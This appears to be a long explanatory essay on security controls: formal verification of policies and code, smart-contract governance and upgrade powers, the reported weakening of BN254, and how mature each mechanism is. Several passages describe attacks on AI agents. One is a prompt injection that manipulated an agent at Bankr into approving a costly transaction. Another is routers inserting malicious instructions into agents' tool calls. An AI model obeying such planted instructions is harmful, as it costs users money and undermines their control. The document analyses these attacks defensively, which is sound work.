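The proofs cover only what happens after Tether has translated system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the translation misses a copy, the engine will correctly apply the policy to the wrong list of actions. Linux programs can copy data in many ways, so the researchers tested the translation on random chains of file operations, using randomly chosen commands, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. Some methods, such as shared memory, bypass the system calls that Tether tracks, so Tether blocks them. Tether's trusted base (the parts assumed to work correctly) still includes the translation, the network proxy, the operating system's kernel, and Lean's own compiler and runtime, which is the support code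 that every Lean program needs.

### A leak in two steps

Suppose a token contract has two roles. Minters can create tokens, and managers can assign roles. Dana is a manager but not a minter:

| Dana's request | Dana's roles before the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mint 1,000 tokens | Manager | Deny |
| Give Dana the minter role | Manager | Allow |
| Mint 1,000 tokens | Manager, minter | Allow |

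Every decision follows the policy, so a solver that looks for a single request in which someone mints without the minter role will find none. To find the leak, it has to check which roles Dana could obtain. The admin of a ZKsync capped minter has the same power, because it can appoint itself minter.

With a fixed number of people and roles, a program can always find such leaks. Each person either has a role or doesn't, so n people and k roles allow at most 2^(n × k) combinations. Three people and two roles allow 64, which a program can check immediately, but ten people and five roles allow about 10^15.

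The program can take a shortcut if the rules for assigning roles never require someone to lack a role. Losing a role then never helps anyone gain another, so the program can ignore removals. It starts from the current roles, adds every role that someone could assign, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. With ten people and five roles, it can add at most 50 role assignments. In Dana's case, it adds the minter role in the first round.

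### Why no program can find every leak

The problem is much harder if users can also create new accounts and files. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems built on a table of permissions like Anderson's. Commands in these systems check whether certain permissions are present, then add or remove permissions, or create or delete users and files. A permission can leak if some sequence of commands would put it in a cell where it was absent before. The paper proves that no program can correctly determine, for every such system, whether a given permission can leak.

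They showed that a table of permissions can imitate any computer program. Each position in the program's memory becomes a user, and the permissions in the table record what is stored there and what the program is doing. Creating another user adds memory. They arranged the commands that change the table so that a particular permission leaks if, and only if, the program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will stop, so no general method can determine whether the permission will leak.

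This rules out a method that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular one. Harrison and colleagues also found that the question becomes decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. It can also be decided, though possibly very slowly, if nobody can create new users or files. *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a method that takes time proportional to the system's size when permissions spread only through fixed "take" and "grant" rules.

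Cedar's analysis avoids the problem by solving an easier one. It tests single requests against fixed policies, and evaluating a request never changes those policies. This makes exact answers possible, but it also means the analysis would miss Dana's leak.

### Proving that a rule survives every step

One way to prove something about sequences of any length is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. If Dana's company wants only its treasury staff to be minters, the invariant is "every minter works in treasury". The proof fails at the step where a manager assigns the role, because nothing requires the recipient to work there. Adding that requirement to the contract would make the proof work and prevent managers from assigning the role to anyone outside treasury.

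Sistla and colleagues use invariants to check Tether's policies. The policy writer describes a forbidden state, such as an agent whose context contains secret data. A language model then tries to prove that no permitted sequence reaches that state, or to find one that does. Lean checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model. If the model finds neither within its search budget, the question remains open.

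The core of one proof is short. Let c be the label of the agent's context, and suppose that it starts no higher than Sensitive:

c ⊑ Sensitive

Here ⊑ means "no higher than". Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise c, and the policy allows either action only if the data's label, d, is also no higher than Sensitive. The new label is the higher of the two:

c ⊔ d ⊑ Sensitive

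Every permitted action therefore preserves the condition, no matter how many actions the agent takes. The complete proof also shows that data labelled Secret at the start never reaches the context by another path.

The researchers proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One ensures that Secret data can never leave the local network. Another prevents an agent from gaining administrator privileges after it has seen untrusted data. A language model helped to revise the policy, and each new draft had to satisfy all seven invariants, which also protected the policy from revisions that would break them.

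#### Minted never exceeds the cap

A capped minter's main promise is an invariant too:

minted ≤ cap

A new contract has minted nothing, so the condition holds at the start, and the minting function rejects any request that would break it. If no other function can lower the recorded total or change the cap, the condition holds after every call. A verification tool can check that each function preserves the condition for every possible input.

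The proof has to use the same arithmetic as the contract. In some languages, a total that is too large to store wraps around to zero and continues from there. Suppose the largest number a contract can store is 255, its cap is 200 tokens and it has already minted 150. A request for 120 more should fail, because the total would be 270. But 270 wraps around to 14, which is below the cap, so the request passes. A proof that used ordinary whole numbers would miss this. Ethereum contracts can store much larger numbers, and since version 0.8, Solidity, the main language for writing them, has rejected calculations that overflow by default.

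The invariant also covers only one contract's record of what it has minted, but a token can have several minters. Limiting the whole supply requires an invariant about the token itself, and the proof must cover everyone who can mint or authorise others to mint.

### How AI has changed the cost

The best-known example of software verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few companies could afford that much work.

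Language models are well suited to this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so their mistakes waste time but don't make a false proof pass. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude produced proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

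The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into exact specifications and proved that the programs would pass for every input within a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* give the details:

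| | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Programs | 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries |
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB |
| Type of program | Single-threaded, with all its code in one file |
| Environment | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux |
| Proof checker | Rocq, a tool similar to Lean |

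Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, fixed them, and proved the property for the corrected code. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

These proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The library proofs show only that certain programs don't fail in certain ways. A password checker that accepted every password could satisfy the same property. The proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call. The comparison with 20 person-years therefore shows that AI can now prove a narrow, useful property for many libraries at once, but not how much work a proof like seL4's would now take.

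*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more common in servers than RISC-V processors. AI models produced the proof with expert guidance. Zellic, a security firm, believes it is the first published proof to cover an x86 Linux program from start to finish.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Anthropic tested this indirectly by asking Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic bugs, which are bugs that violate a rule the program should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for the two best methods:

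| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The supplied rule was the one the bug violated, so it was also a strong hint. A developer who writes down a rule in advance doesn't know whether the code breaks it. Still, the results suggest that a clearly stated rule helps even a capable model a great deal.

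### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part of verification is now choosing the specification and the model. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but most of their evidence comes from other researchers.

In one test, a language model had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 45. The translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement applied to no cases and could be proved in Lean. A proof that "no auditor can mint" would be just as empty if the formal model of the contract had no way to make anyone an auditor. Developers can guard against this by finding at least one case that satisfies the assumptions. They can also deliberately break the rule in a copy of the code and confirm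 that the proof then fails.

In another study, AI models described real systems in a formal language. Nearly all the descriptions had valid syntax, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the code. When Claude described the part of the etcd database that keeps its copies in agreement, it produced little more than the textbook version of the method. Proofs about that description could all be valid and still show nothing about etcd. Even when the description is accurate, a proof covers only the properties people chose to check. Lido's proof, for example, established a minimum length for rage quits but no maximum.

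The developers of Monad, a blockchain, dealt with this problem in two stages. They first modelled their rules for ensuring that accounts can pay transaction fees, while the design existed only as a document. Within a few weeks they found that a balance check mistakenly covered only the sender. According to category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, they later proved that the finished C++ function was equivalent to their model. This proof gives a stronger guarantee than Cedar's random comparison, but it covers only one function.

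Policies also take time to get right because the people who write them discover legitimate exceptions only once the policies are in use. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Proofs can show that a revision preserves the important rules, but not which exceptions people will need.

### Compilers, processors and proof checkers

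A proof about source code depends on the compiler translating the code the way the proof assumes. In 2009, researchers found that the compiler GCC had removed a safety check when it compiled a Linux network driver, although the check was still in the source code. The driver used a pointer (the address of some data) before checking that it was valid. The rules of C let GCC assume that a program never uses an invalid pointer, so GCC treated the later check as unnecessary. Without the check, an attacker could take control of the computer.

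Anthropic and Zellic avoid this problem by proving properties of the compiled program. They still have to assume that the processor behaves like their mathematical model. A fault in the chip could break that assumption, and an attacker might learn secrets from the chip's timing without breaking any rule in the model.

Verification tools have bugs too. In the summer of 2026, a flaw in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Using several independent checkers reduces this risk. When the Lean community checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, two of the checkers came with proofs that they could not accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann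 Hypothesis* (2026).

A sound proof doesn't protect a program from faults in the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. Tether's policy engine depends on the same runtime. Anthropic's search for logic bugs also found new flaws in the Rust compiler, which Cedar's production engine depends on, though Help Net Security doesn't connect the flaws to Cedar.

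### Balancer: an assumption in a comment

Balancer is an exchange on Ethereum where traders swap tokens with shared pools. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from pools running its second version or copies of its code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), from OpenZeppelin, trace the theft to a rounding error.

The contracts work in whole numbers, and one function always rounded down after multiplying an amount by an exchange rate. At a rate of about 1.058, this hardly matters for 17 million units, which become 17,988,250 instead of 17,988,250.9. But 17 units become 17 instead of 17.99, a loss of more than 5%. The attacker reduced the pools' balances to tiny amounts, then made repeated small swaps, paying too little because of this error.

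OpenZeppelin had audited earlier pools in February and March 2021. According to a comment in that code, the function caused no rounding error unless later code replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. From July 2021, Balancer added new types of pool whose code replaced that second function. OpenZeppelin's second audit, in August and September, did not cover the vulnerable pools. In all, four firms reviewed parts of the code, each with a different scope. OpenZeppelin has an interest in showing that it didn't miss the flaw, but its account gives the dates and identifiers of the code changes, so others can check it.

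An audit is a review by people, but a proof could have failed in the same two ways. If its model had used exact fractions, it would not have included the rounding error. And a proof about the pools of early 2021 would not have covered the ones Balancer added later. But developers can rerun a machine-checked proof after every change. If they had written the comment's assumption as a condition for the proof checker, the new pools would have failed the check as soon as Balancer added them.

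## Who can change the rule, and what if no one can?

A proof about a contract no longer applies once someone replaces the contract's code. A hard control takes discretion away from the people who act under a rule and leaves it with whoever can rewrite, suspend or replace that rule. Fernández describes this with a distinction from the economists Buchanan and Tullock, who in 1962 separated choosing rules from choosing actions within them. For example, setting a minter's cap at 10 million ZK is choosing a rule, and minting 2 million ZK for a particular payee is choosing an action within it.

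### What ZKsync's voters can still do

Suppose a ZKsync programme has a minter capped at 10 million ZK, and its managers decide they need 15 million. Nobody can raise the cap, but token holders can vote to authorise a second minter, capped at 5 million, to bring the total to 15 million. They could also raise the token's maximum supply through a protocol upgrade. The programme's managers can't make either change by themselves.

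Voters can also withdraw authority. ZKsync's early capped minters had no function for closing them. A proposal listed on Goverland, which tracks governance votes, would therefore make the token contract reject requests from the Ignite programme's minters. One of those minters had about 11.5 million of its 50 million tokens left to mint. The proposal would stop it from minting them without changing its cap.

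Upgrades to the network itself need more than a vote. OpenZeppelin (2024) audited the contracts that control them and described these steps:

1. Token holders approve the upgrade.
2. Six of the 12 members of the Security Council approve it.
3. The Guardians, a separate group of eight, have three days to veto it, which takes five of them.
4. After one more day, the upgrade can run.

In an emergency, the Security Council, the Guardians and the ZKsync Foundation can together approve an immediate upgrade without a token vote, according to the ZKsync Association's *ZKsync Governance Procedures* (2024). According to the audit, this requires at least nine council members and five Guardians. The council can also freeze the network by itself, for up to 12 hours or up to seven days, and must then wait before doing so again.

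OpenZeppelin noted that the code places no restriction on what an approved upgrade may do, so the council and the Guardians have to check every call themselves. After the theft of April 2025, according to ZKsync, Matter Labs prepared an emergency upgrade that would have destroyed the stolen tokens still in the thief's account on the network. The three bodies collected all the signatures in less than 23 hours and kept the upgrade in reserve, but never used it. The code would also have allowed an approved upgrade to destroy tokens in any other account.

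### A key, a council, a delay or nobody

Most systems place the power to change their rules in one of four ways, or combine several of them:

| Arrangement | Who can change the rule | Fastest repair once a fix is ready | What an attacker needs to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin key | The key's holder | Minutes | One key |
| Council with emergency powers | A set number of members | Hours | That many members' signatures |
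| Amendment after a delay | Voters or signers, after a public wait | Days or weeks | Enough votes or signatures, and nobody who stops the change in time |
| Unchangeable code | Nobody | Never | No amount of votes or keys is enough |

An admin key is the easiest to use and to steal. A council is harder to capture, but its members hold power that ordinary users lack, so its composition matters. Base, a network the exchange Coinbase built on Ethereum, requires nine of 12 parties to approve an upgrade. Coinbase is one of the 12, so it can't change the rules alone, and any four of the others can block a change.

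Designers can also narrow what a council may do. According to ENS's *Security Council*, the council that protects the ENS DAO acts only against harmful proposals in an emergency. It can't propose or amend anything, and its authority expires. If its members turned hostile, they could obstruct the DAO for a while but couldn't take its treasury. ZKsync's emergency signers can repair almost anything, so they could also do more damage.

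A delay lets more people take part in the decision, and a system such as Lido's can lengthen the delay when enough depositors object. But an attacker can seize voting power, as happened at Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a payment. Nobody can change the code of the pools that hold its money, though a DAO votes on other matters. In 2023 a malicious proposal passed and gave an attacker a majority of the votes, according to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*. The attacker sold about $800,000 worth of the DAO's tokens. In June 2026 researchers warned about another proposal, presented as a new fee structure. They said it would replace the DAO's governance address, which held $23 million in tokens, with an attacker's address that began with the same 15 characters.

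If the DAO had been able to change the pools' code, the 2023 attacker could probably have taken the depositors' money too. Because no one could change the code, the attacker couldn't do this, and there was no admin for a thief to deceive or a government to pressure.

#### Locked out by accident

A system can also become unchangeable by accident. OpenZeppelin found that in an early version of ZKsync's upgrade contract, the developers had not set the address of the network whose votes the contract was supposed to check. That value was immutable, so nobody could have added it after deployment, and no upgrade could have started through the normal process. The developers corrected it before launch.

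A smaller risk remained because a proposal may name a single address allowed to execute it. If the holder of that address refuses or loses the key, the upgrade doesn't happen, even after the voters, the council and the Guardians have all agreed. They would have to start again with a new proposal.

Entrenchment is a slower version of the same problem. An unchangeable rule binds people who had no part in choosing it, and it keeps applying after the facts behind it have changed. The people who write it have to be right about the code and everything the code relies on, for as long as anyone uses it.

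### The BN254 warning

Tornado Cash lets a user deposit a fixed amount of ether in a pool and later withdraw it to a different address. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The contract relies on an elliptic curve called BN254 to check the proof, and anyone who could forge a proof could withdraw other people's money.

On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks because the elliptic curve BN254 was no longer secure. The Block reports that Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, advised users to assume that well-resourced attackers could break it with existing computers. Drake saw a real chance that a forged proof could empty Tornado Cash at a computing cost far below the value of its deposits.

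The same weakness left different systems with very different options:

| System | Amount at stake | Possible repair | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | 306,483 ether, about $444 million | None | Every depositor |
| Railgun, another privacy service | About $100 million | An upgrade by vote within seven days | Voters |
| Many layer-2 networks, which are built on top of Ethereum | Differs by network | An upgrade, with a council as a second safeguard | Developers and councils |

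Nobody can replace the curve in Tornado Cash, pause withdrawals or stop new deposits. Some users made new deposits in the first hour after the warning. Withdrawals then picked up, and the pool for deposits of 100 ether lost 5,300 ether in just under two hours. At that pace, emptying all four ether pools would take more than four days. Every depositor would also have to hear the warning and still have the secret note needed to withdraw. If the owner has lost the note, the money will stay in the pool, where the first person who learns to forge a proof can take it.

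Railgun's voters can protect everyone at once, including users who never hear about the problem. But seven days is a long time if an attacker can already forge proofs, and the vote can't help until the developers have a safe replacement. A council can act faster. Drake said that none of the layer-2 networks he had reviewed relied on BN254 alone, because each had another safeguard, such as a council that watches withdrawals. He advised them to upgrade in due course without rushing, since a hurried upgrade can introduce a worse flaw than the one it removes.

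Amendable code has a clear advantage in this case, but one case isn't a fair basis for comparing the two designs. For years, Tornado Cash's depositors didn't have to trust any council or voter with hundreds of millions of dollars, and the 2023 takeover could not extend to the pools. But because no one could change the pools, depositors had to rescue their own money when the cryptography weakened.

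#### What is still secret

The public evidence for the weakness is thin. Neither Drake nor the foundation said who had found it or how an attack would work. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They didn't name the affected systems, so BN254 could plausibly be one of them, but this is unconfirmed. No forged proof appears to have been reported by 6 December.

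Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote that people with direct knowledge had not spoken publicly, and that the picture came from "whisper networks" that had been right before. The Block also quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, who objected that Buterin's figures rested on unreviewed estimates and left out the enormous amount of memory an attack would need. Ian Miers, a cryptographer at the University of Maryland, said Buterin's account matched what he had heard, though only third hand.

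### From unreachable to expensive

The secrecy matters well beyond Tornado Cash, because elliptic curves also protect the signatures behind multisigs, minters and most wallets. A private key is a very large number k. The matching public key Q is what results from adding a fixed point G on the curve to itself k times:

Q = k × G

Computing Q from k is easy, and working back from Q to k is believed to be extremely hard. Cryptographers measure the difficulty in bits, where b bits of security mean about 2^b steps of work, so each lost bit halves the work. For a well-chosen curve with n-bit keys, the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Ethereum and Bitcoin wallets use a curve called secp256k1, for which n is 256:

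2^(256/2) = 2^128

In a post on 3 December, which The Block reprints, Drake guessed that AI had found a better attack, perhaps one that takes 2^(n/3) steps. This would leave about 85 bits:

2^(256/3) ≈ 2^85

The attack would take about 7 trillion times less work, but still a great deal. Drake called the guess speculation. He suggested that the industry should no longer treat breaking a key as physically impossible, only as extremely costly.

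BN254 was already weaker because its extra mathematical structure, which makes proofs easier to check, also gives attackers more to work with. Its designers had aimed for 128 bits of security. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, a note in an earlier audit, put it at about 102 bits after researchers improved a known attack, and noted that the cryptocurrency Zcash had already switched to another curve for this reason. Buterin estimated 78 bits before the new discoveries and perhaps 60 after them, with a lot of uncertainty. A fall from 78 to 60 would reduce the work needed for an attack by a factor of about 260,000. Ariel Gabizon, another cryptographer, questioned whether the old and new weaknesses would add up in this way.

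If these guesses are roughly right, a multisig is hard only against attackers who lack the resources to break its keys. Fernández's remark about energy and innovation applies quite literally here, since new mathematics could make every key easier to break at once.

#### Nine signatures add three bits

More signers offer little protection against this kind of attack, because a mathematical weakness affects all the keys together. If breaking one key costs C, and each key needs separate work, then breaking enough keys for an m-of-n multisig costs at most:

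m × C

For a council that needs nine signatures, this takes nine times the work of one, which adds only about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9), compared with the roughly 43 bits that Drake's guessed attack would remove.

Caps hold up better, because checking a total against a cap doesn't depend on any secret. Limits also give attackers less reason to break a key. If the computation costs $10 million, nobody seeking a profit will spend it on a key that can take only $400,000, but a key that can upgrade a whole network may be worth the price. Drake expects the largest targets to face the greatest risk.

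Signers can also hide their public keys from attackers. An address contains only a hash of the public key, and nobody is known to be able to recover the key from the hash. The public key usually becomes visible when the account first signs something, so Drake urged large custodians and security councils to move to a new key after every signature. Binance, one of the largest exchanges, announced that it would move its reserves to addresses whose public keys had never appeared on a blockchain, according to The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026). A council can follow Drake's advice only if the contract lets it replace its members' keys. If the developers made the list of signers permanent to prevent a takeover, the exposed keys stay in place.

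Every contract on Ethereum also depends on the network's validators, the computers that agree on new blocks. They sign their votes with another curve, BLS12-381, which Buterin said nation states may be able to break and called "no longer comfortably safe". The foundation said the BN254 problem did not put the blockchain itself at risk, but it is speeding up a move to signatures based on hashes, which Buterin considers less likely to suffer the same kind of surprise. Ethereum can make this move because its own rules can change when enough of its operators adopt new software, even if a contract running on it can't be changed.

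Until the move is complete, the people who know about the attack have unusual power. Buterin would prefer the AI companies to disclose which systems are affected and how badly, so that those systems can be upgraded and people don't panic needlessly about the others. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Both positions are reasonable, but Drake expects freely available models to find the same results within months, which would limit the time defenders have.

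### Does the bottom layer have to be rigid?

All four arrangements assume that software with fixed rules should ultimately decide whose instructions count. Nathan Schneider (not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*) studies how online communities govern themselves, and he used to share this assumption. He was concerned that whoever runs the server for a forum or group chat usually ends up ruling the group. He and his colleagues proposed giving the administrator's powers to predictable software, to which a community could attach modules, such as one for voting to remove a moderator.

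Schneider reluctantly changed his mind in *Constitutional agents for online governance* (February 2026). Systems of this kind had proved hard to build, and people gamed them, because they could obey the letter of a clear rule while breaking its spirit. Complicated rules also favour experts, although the software was supposed to take power away from them. Meanwhile, AI agents had become able to run technical systems from plain-language instructions, and Anthropic had chosen to guide its model Claude with a long essay instead of a list of commands.

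Schneider suggests giving each community a bot with administrator powers and a constitution that its members write in ordinary language. The bot would interpret the constitution, hold the votes it requires and carry out the results. It could at least try to apply a rule like "treat newcomers kindly", which a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's prototype, *agentic-govbot*, records which part of the constitution supports each action and lets a supermajority reverse what the bot has done.

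By the adversary test, such a constitution is a soft control, because a member could sway the bot with a message that contains a planted instruction or a good argument. The override is a hard control only if separate software, which the bot can't alter, counts the votes and can remove the bot's powers. Schneider allows for such fixed checks, so his proposal still leaves room for a rigid layer, though a much thinner one. How thin that layer can safely be depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake. A community can restore a deleted post or readmit a banned member, but it can't recall a payment to a thief.

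ZKsync reverses this division of work, with fixed code carrying out the rules and people exercising judgment over them. Its Guardians may veto a proposal that conflicts with the project's statement of values, entirely at their own discretion. A ZK Nation post quoted by Tally, a governance platform, defends this combination by arguing that contracts can enforce rules but fail to protect the values behind them, while hostile people can capture a purely human system. Schneider's bots would cost much less than a panel of eight, which small communities could never afford, but they would also give a new party power over the rules. Lepore (2026), in *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?*, sees Claude's constitution as a transfer of public responsibility from government to private technology firms. Even if a community wrote every word of its own constitution, the company behind the model could still change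 how the bot interprets it. Schneider's prototype can avoid this by using a model that runs on the community's own computer, but then whoever administers that computer can change the bot.

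## How mature is each mechanism?

A control can work as designed and still be too new for anyone to know how it will fail. Five criteria help to judge its maturity:

- how long people have used it
- how much money or traffic it protects
- how it has fared against real attackers
- whether outsiders have checked it
- whether developers share a standard for building it

A mechanism's age alone is weak evidence of its maturity. The signature flaw in Zodiac's modules sat in public code for more than two and a half years before anyone exploited it. The attack record also overrepresents successful thefts, because they become public, while thieves who give up usually leave no trace.

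In the table, "established" means organisations have relied on a mechanism for years to protect large sums or many users. "Early production" means real users depend on it, but its record is short or its standards are incomplete. "Research prototype" means nearly all the evidence for it comes from tests.

| Mechanism | In use | Protects | Record against attackers | Outside checks | Shared standard | Mark |
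|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelocks | Since 2022 or earlier | Large lending and staking services | Fail when nobody watches the queue | Audits, and proofs for Lido | Minimum exit periods for some networks | Established |
| Scoped permissions | Since 2023 or earlier | Wallets holding millions of dollars | Several large thefts in 2026 | Uneven | Partial | Early production |
| Rate limits | Since 2025 or earlier at ZKsync | Token creation and withdrawals | Drift's attacker loosened them first | Audits | ERC-7265, unfinished | Early production |
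| Tool gates | Since late 2025 at AWS | Agents' tool calls | Little public record | Mostly developers' own tests | None yet | Early production |
| Information flow control | For AI agents, since 2025 | Mainly test tasks | Test attacks only | A few outside comparisons | None yet | Research prototype |
| Isolation | Since the early 1970s | Cloud services and coding agents | Leaks through permitted routes | Public code and long study | Partial | Established |
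| Verified access rules | Since 2018 or earlier at AWS | Cloud access policies | Little public record | Proof checkers | None for what to prove | Early production |

Timelocks count as established because large services depend on them, and their best-known failures happened when the delay was missing or nobody was watching during it. Isolation also counts as established because cloud companies use it to run strangers' code, although owners are still learning which routes out they need to close when they isolate an agent.

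Scoped permissions protect large sums but are still in early production because of flawed modules and broad roles. Web services have long used rate limits, but blockchain developers still design most of theirs case by case. A major vendor backs tool gates, and there is almost no public record of real attacks on them. AWS has long used a solver to compare fixed policies, but proofs about sequences of actions still require a separate project for each system. Information flow control for agents is still a research prototype because the evidence for systems such as Tether comes from benchmarks.

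### Four levels of admin power

*Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (Trail of Bits, 2025) gives a more detailed scale for smart contracts, with four levels based on how much damage a stolen key can do. Its example is a lending service whose administrators can accept new assets, set risk limits, collect fees, pause the service and replace its code.

| Level | Who holds these powers | What a successful attacker gets |
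|---|---|---|
| 1 | One key | Every power, at once |
| 2 | One multisig | Every power, at once |
| 3 | Several roles, most of them behind timelocks | The powers of one role, usually after a wait |
| 4 | Nobody, or almost nobody | Few or no admin powers |

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 makes the theft harder but no smaller, if the multisig requires more than one signature. StablR, which issues stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value), controlled minting through a wallet that had three keys but needed only one signature. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of obtaining each key, the chance of obtaining at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so the wallet was weaker than an account with a single key. In May 2026 an attacker with one of the keys removed the legitimate operators and minted about $13.5 million in unbacked tokens, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer*.

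At Level 3, Trail of Bits recommends at least four roles. The role that replaces code has the most signers and the longest delay, since its holders rarely need to act. A second handles daily settings with a medium signature threshold and delay. A third can pause the service immediately with few signatures, and a fourth can cancel actions waiting in a timelock. Aave, Compound and Lido are examples. The extra roles create more settings to get wrong, and Trail of Bits expects pausing to become less useful as attackers learn to submit transactions privately, which gives defenders no warning.

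Level 4 requires a different design for the lending service. Each new asset gets a separate market with permanent settings, and users choose which markets to trust. If anyone could add new collateral to a shared pool, someone could use a worthless token to drain it. Adding a feature requires new contracts, and users have to move their money to them. Uniswap and Liquity come close to this level but keep a few controls over fees or rewards. An exchange's own storage wallet can't reach Level 4, because someone must be able to pay customers.

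Trail of Bits calls Level 4 the endgame, but the scale measures exposure to stolen keys, not overall safety. Tornado Cash's pools would rank at the top even though nobody could repair them when their cryptography weakened.

### The 43.8% figure and its successors

Trail of Bits supports its case by citing the analysis company Chainalysis, which attributed 43.8% of the funds stolen in 2024 to compromised keys. There is no exact equivalent for 2026. Chainalysis put the share at 88% for the first quarter of 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, but the Bybit theft dominated that quarter.

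The security firm Hacken published a similar number in its *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), which attributes 88.3% of about $764 million in second-quarter losses to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. This category is wider than stolen keys. It includes $292 million from KelpDAO, where attackers needed no signer's key because they deceived the only verifier of messages between blockchains. Without KelpDAO, the category falls to $383 million, or 50% of the quarter's losses. That is closer to the 2024 measure, though it still includes a few thefts that didn't involve a key.

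### What the levels leave out for AI agents

The four levels rank only the powers that administrators hold over a contract, not those that a user gives to an AI agent. A Level 4 exchange would carry out a ruinous trade that an agent had signed, and no administrator could reverse it. Unchained (2026) reports what the security firm Blockaid considers the first theft of this kind, in which someone manipulated an AI agent at Bankr into approving a transaction that cost $216,000. Hacken also lists a first case of prompt injection, possibly the same incident, with a loss of about $174,000.

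The levels also cover only the danger of moving assets, but an agent with no key can still leak a customer list. To rate an agent's controls, an owner would also have to ask, for example, whether every tool call passes through the gate, whether the agent can edit the gate's rules, and where the data it reads can go.

Hacken describes an April 2026 study of routers, outside services that pass messages between an agent and its model. Some routers inserted malicious instructions into the agent's tool calls. A well-behaved model doesn't protect against this, but a gate that checks the call after it leaves the router does.

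### L2BEAT's stages

L2BEAT, a group that rates layer-2 networks, has turned limits on admin power into published requirements. It applies them to rollups, which process transactions themselves but post enough data on Ethereum for others to check the results. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets out three stages:

| Stage | Who can override the code | Time for users to leave before an unwanted upgrade |
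|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few operators | No minimum |
| 1 | A council of at least eight, with 75% agreement | 7 days, unless the council itself makes the upgrade |
| 2 | A council, but only for errors that the code itself can detect | 30 days, except to fix such errors |

One detectable error is a pair of valid proofs that contradict each other. Stage 2 is less strict than Trail of Bits' Level 4 because voters can still upgrade the network after the 30 days.

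L2BEAT also sets a minimum challenge period for optimistic rollups, which accept a result unless someone proves it false in time. The minimum used to be seven days. Ethereum's operators might need six of those to recover if a majority of validators blocked the challenge, which left one day for the challenge itself. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* reduced the minimum for Stage 1:

1 day to outbid an attacker + 4 days for network faults = 5 days

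The one-day period is based on an estimate that a defender could overcome $100 billion in bribes by offering a fee of about $14 million. L2BEAT kept the seven-day period for Stage 2, but it dropped protection against a hostile majority of validators for Stage 1 because Stage 1 users already accept a more likely danger, a council that can change the code immediately.

Developers still disagree about how much a Stage 1 network may rely on its council. If Starknet's usual operator stopped working, three of the 12 council members could take over, but only after getting demanding software running. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that Stage 1 protections should hold even if the council never acts again. A commenter in the same discussion argued that this requirement belongs in Stage 2.

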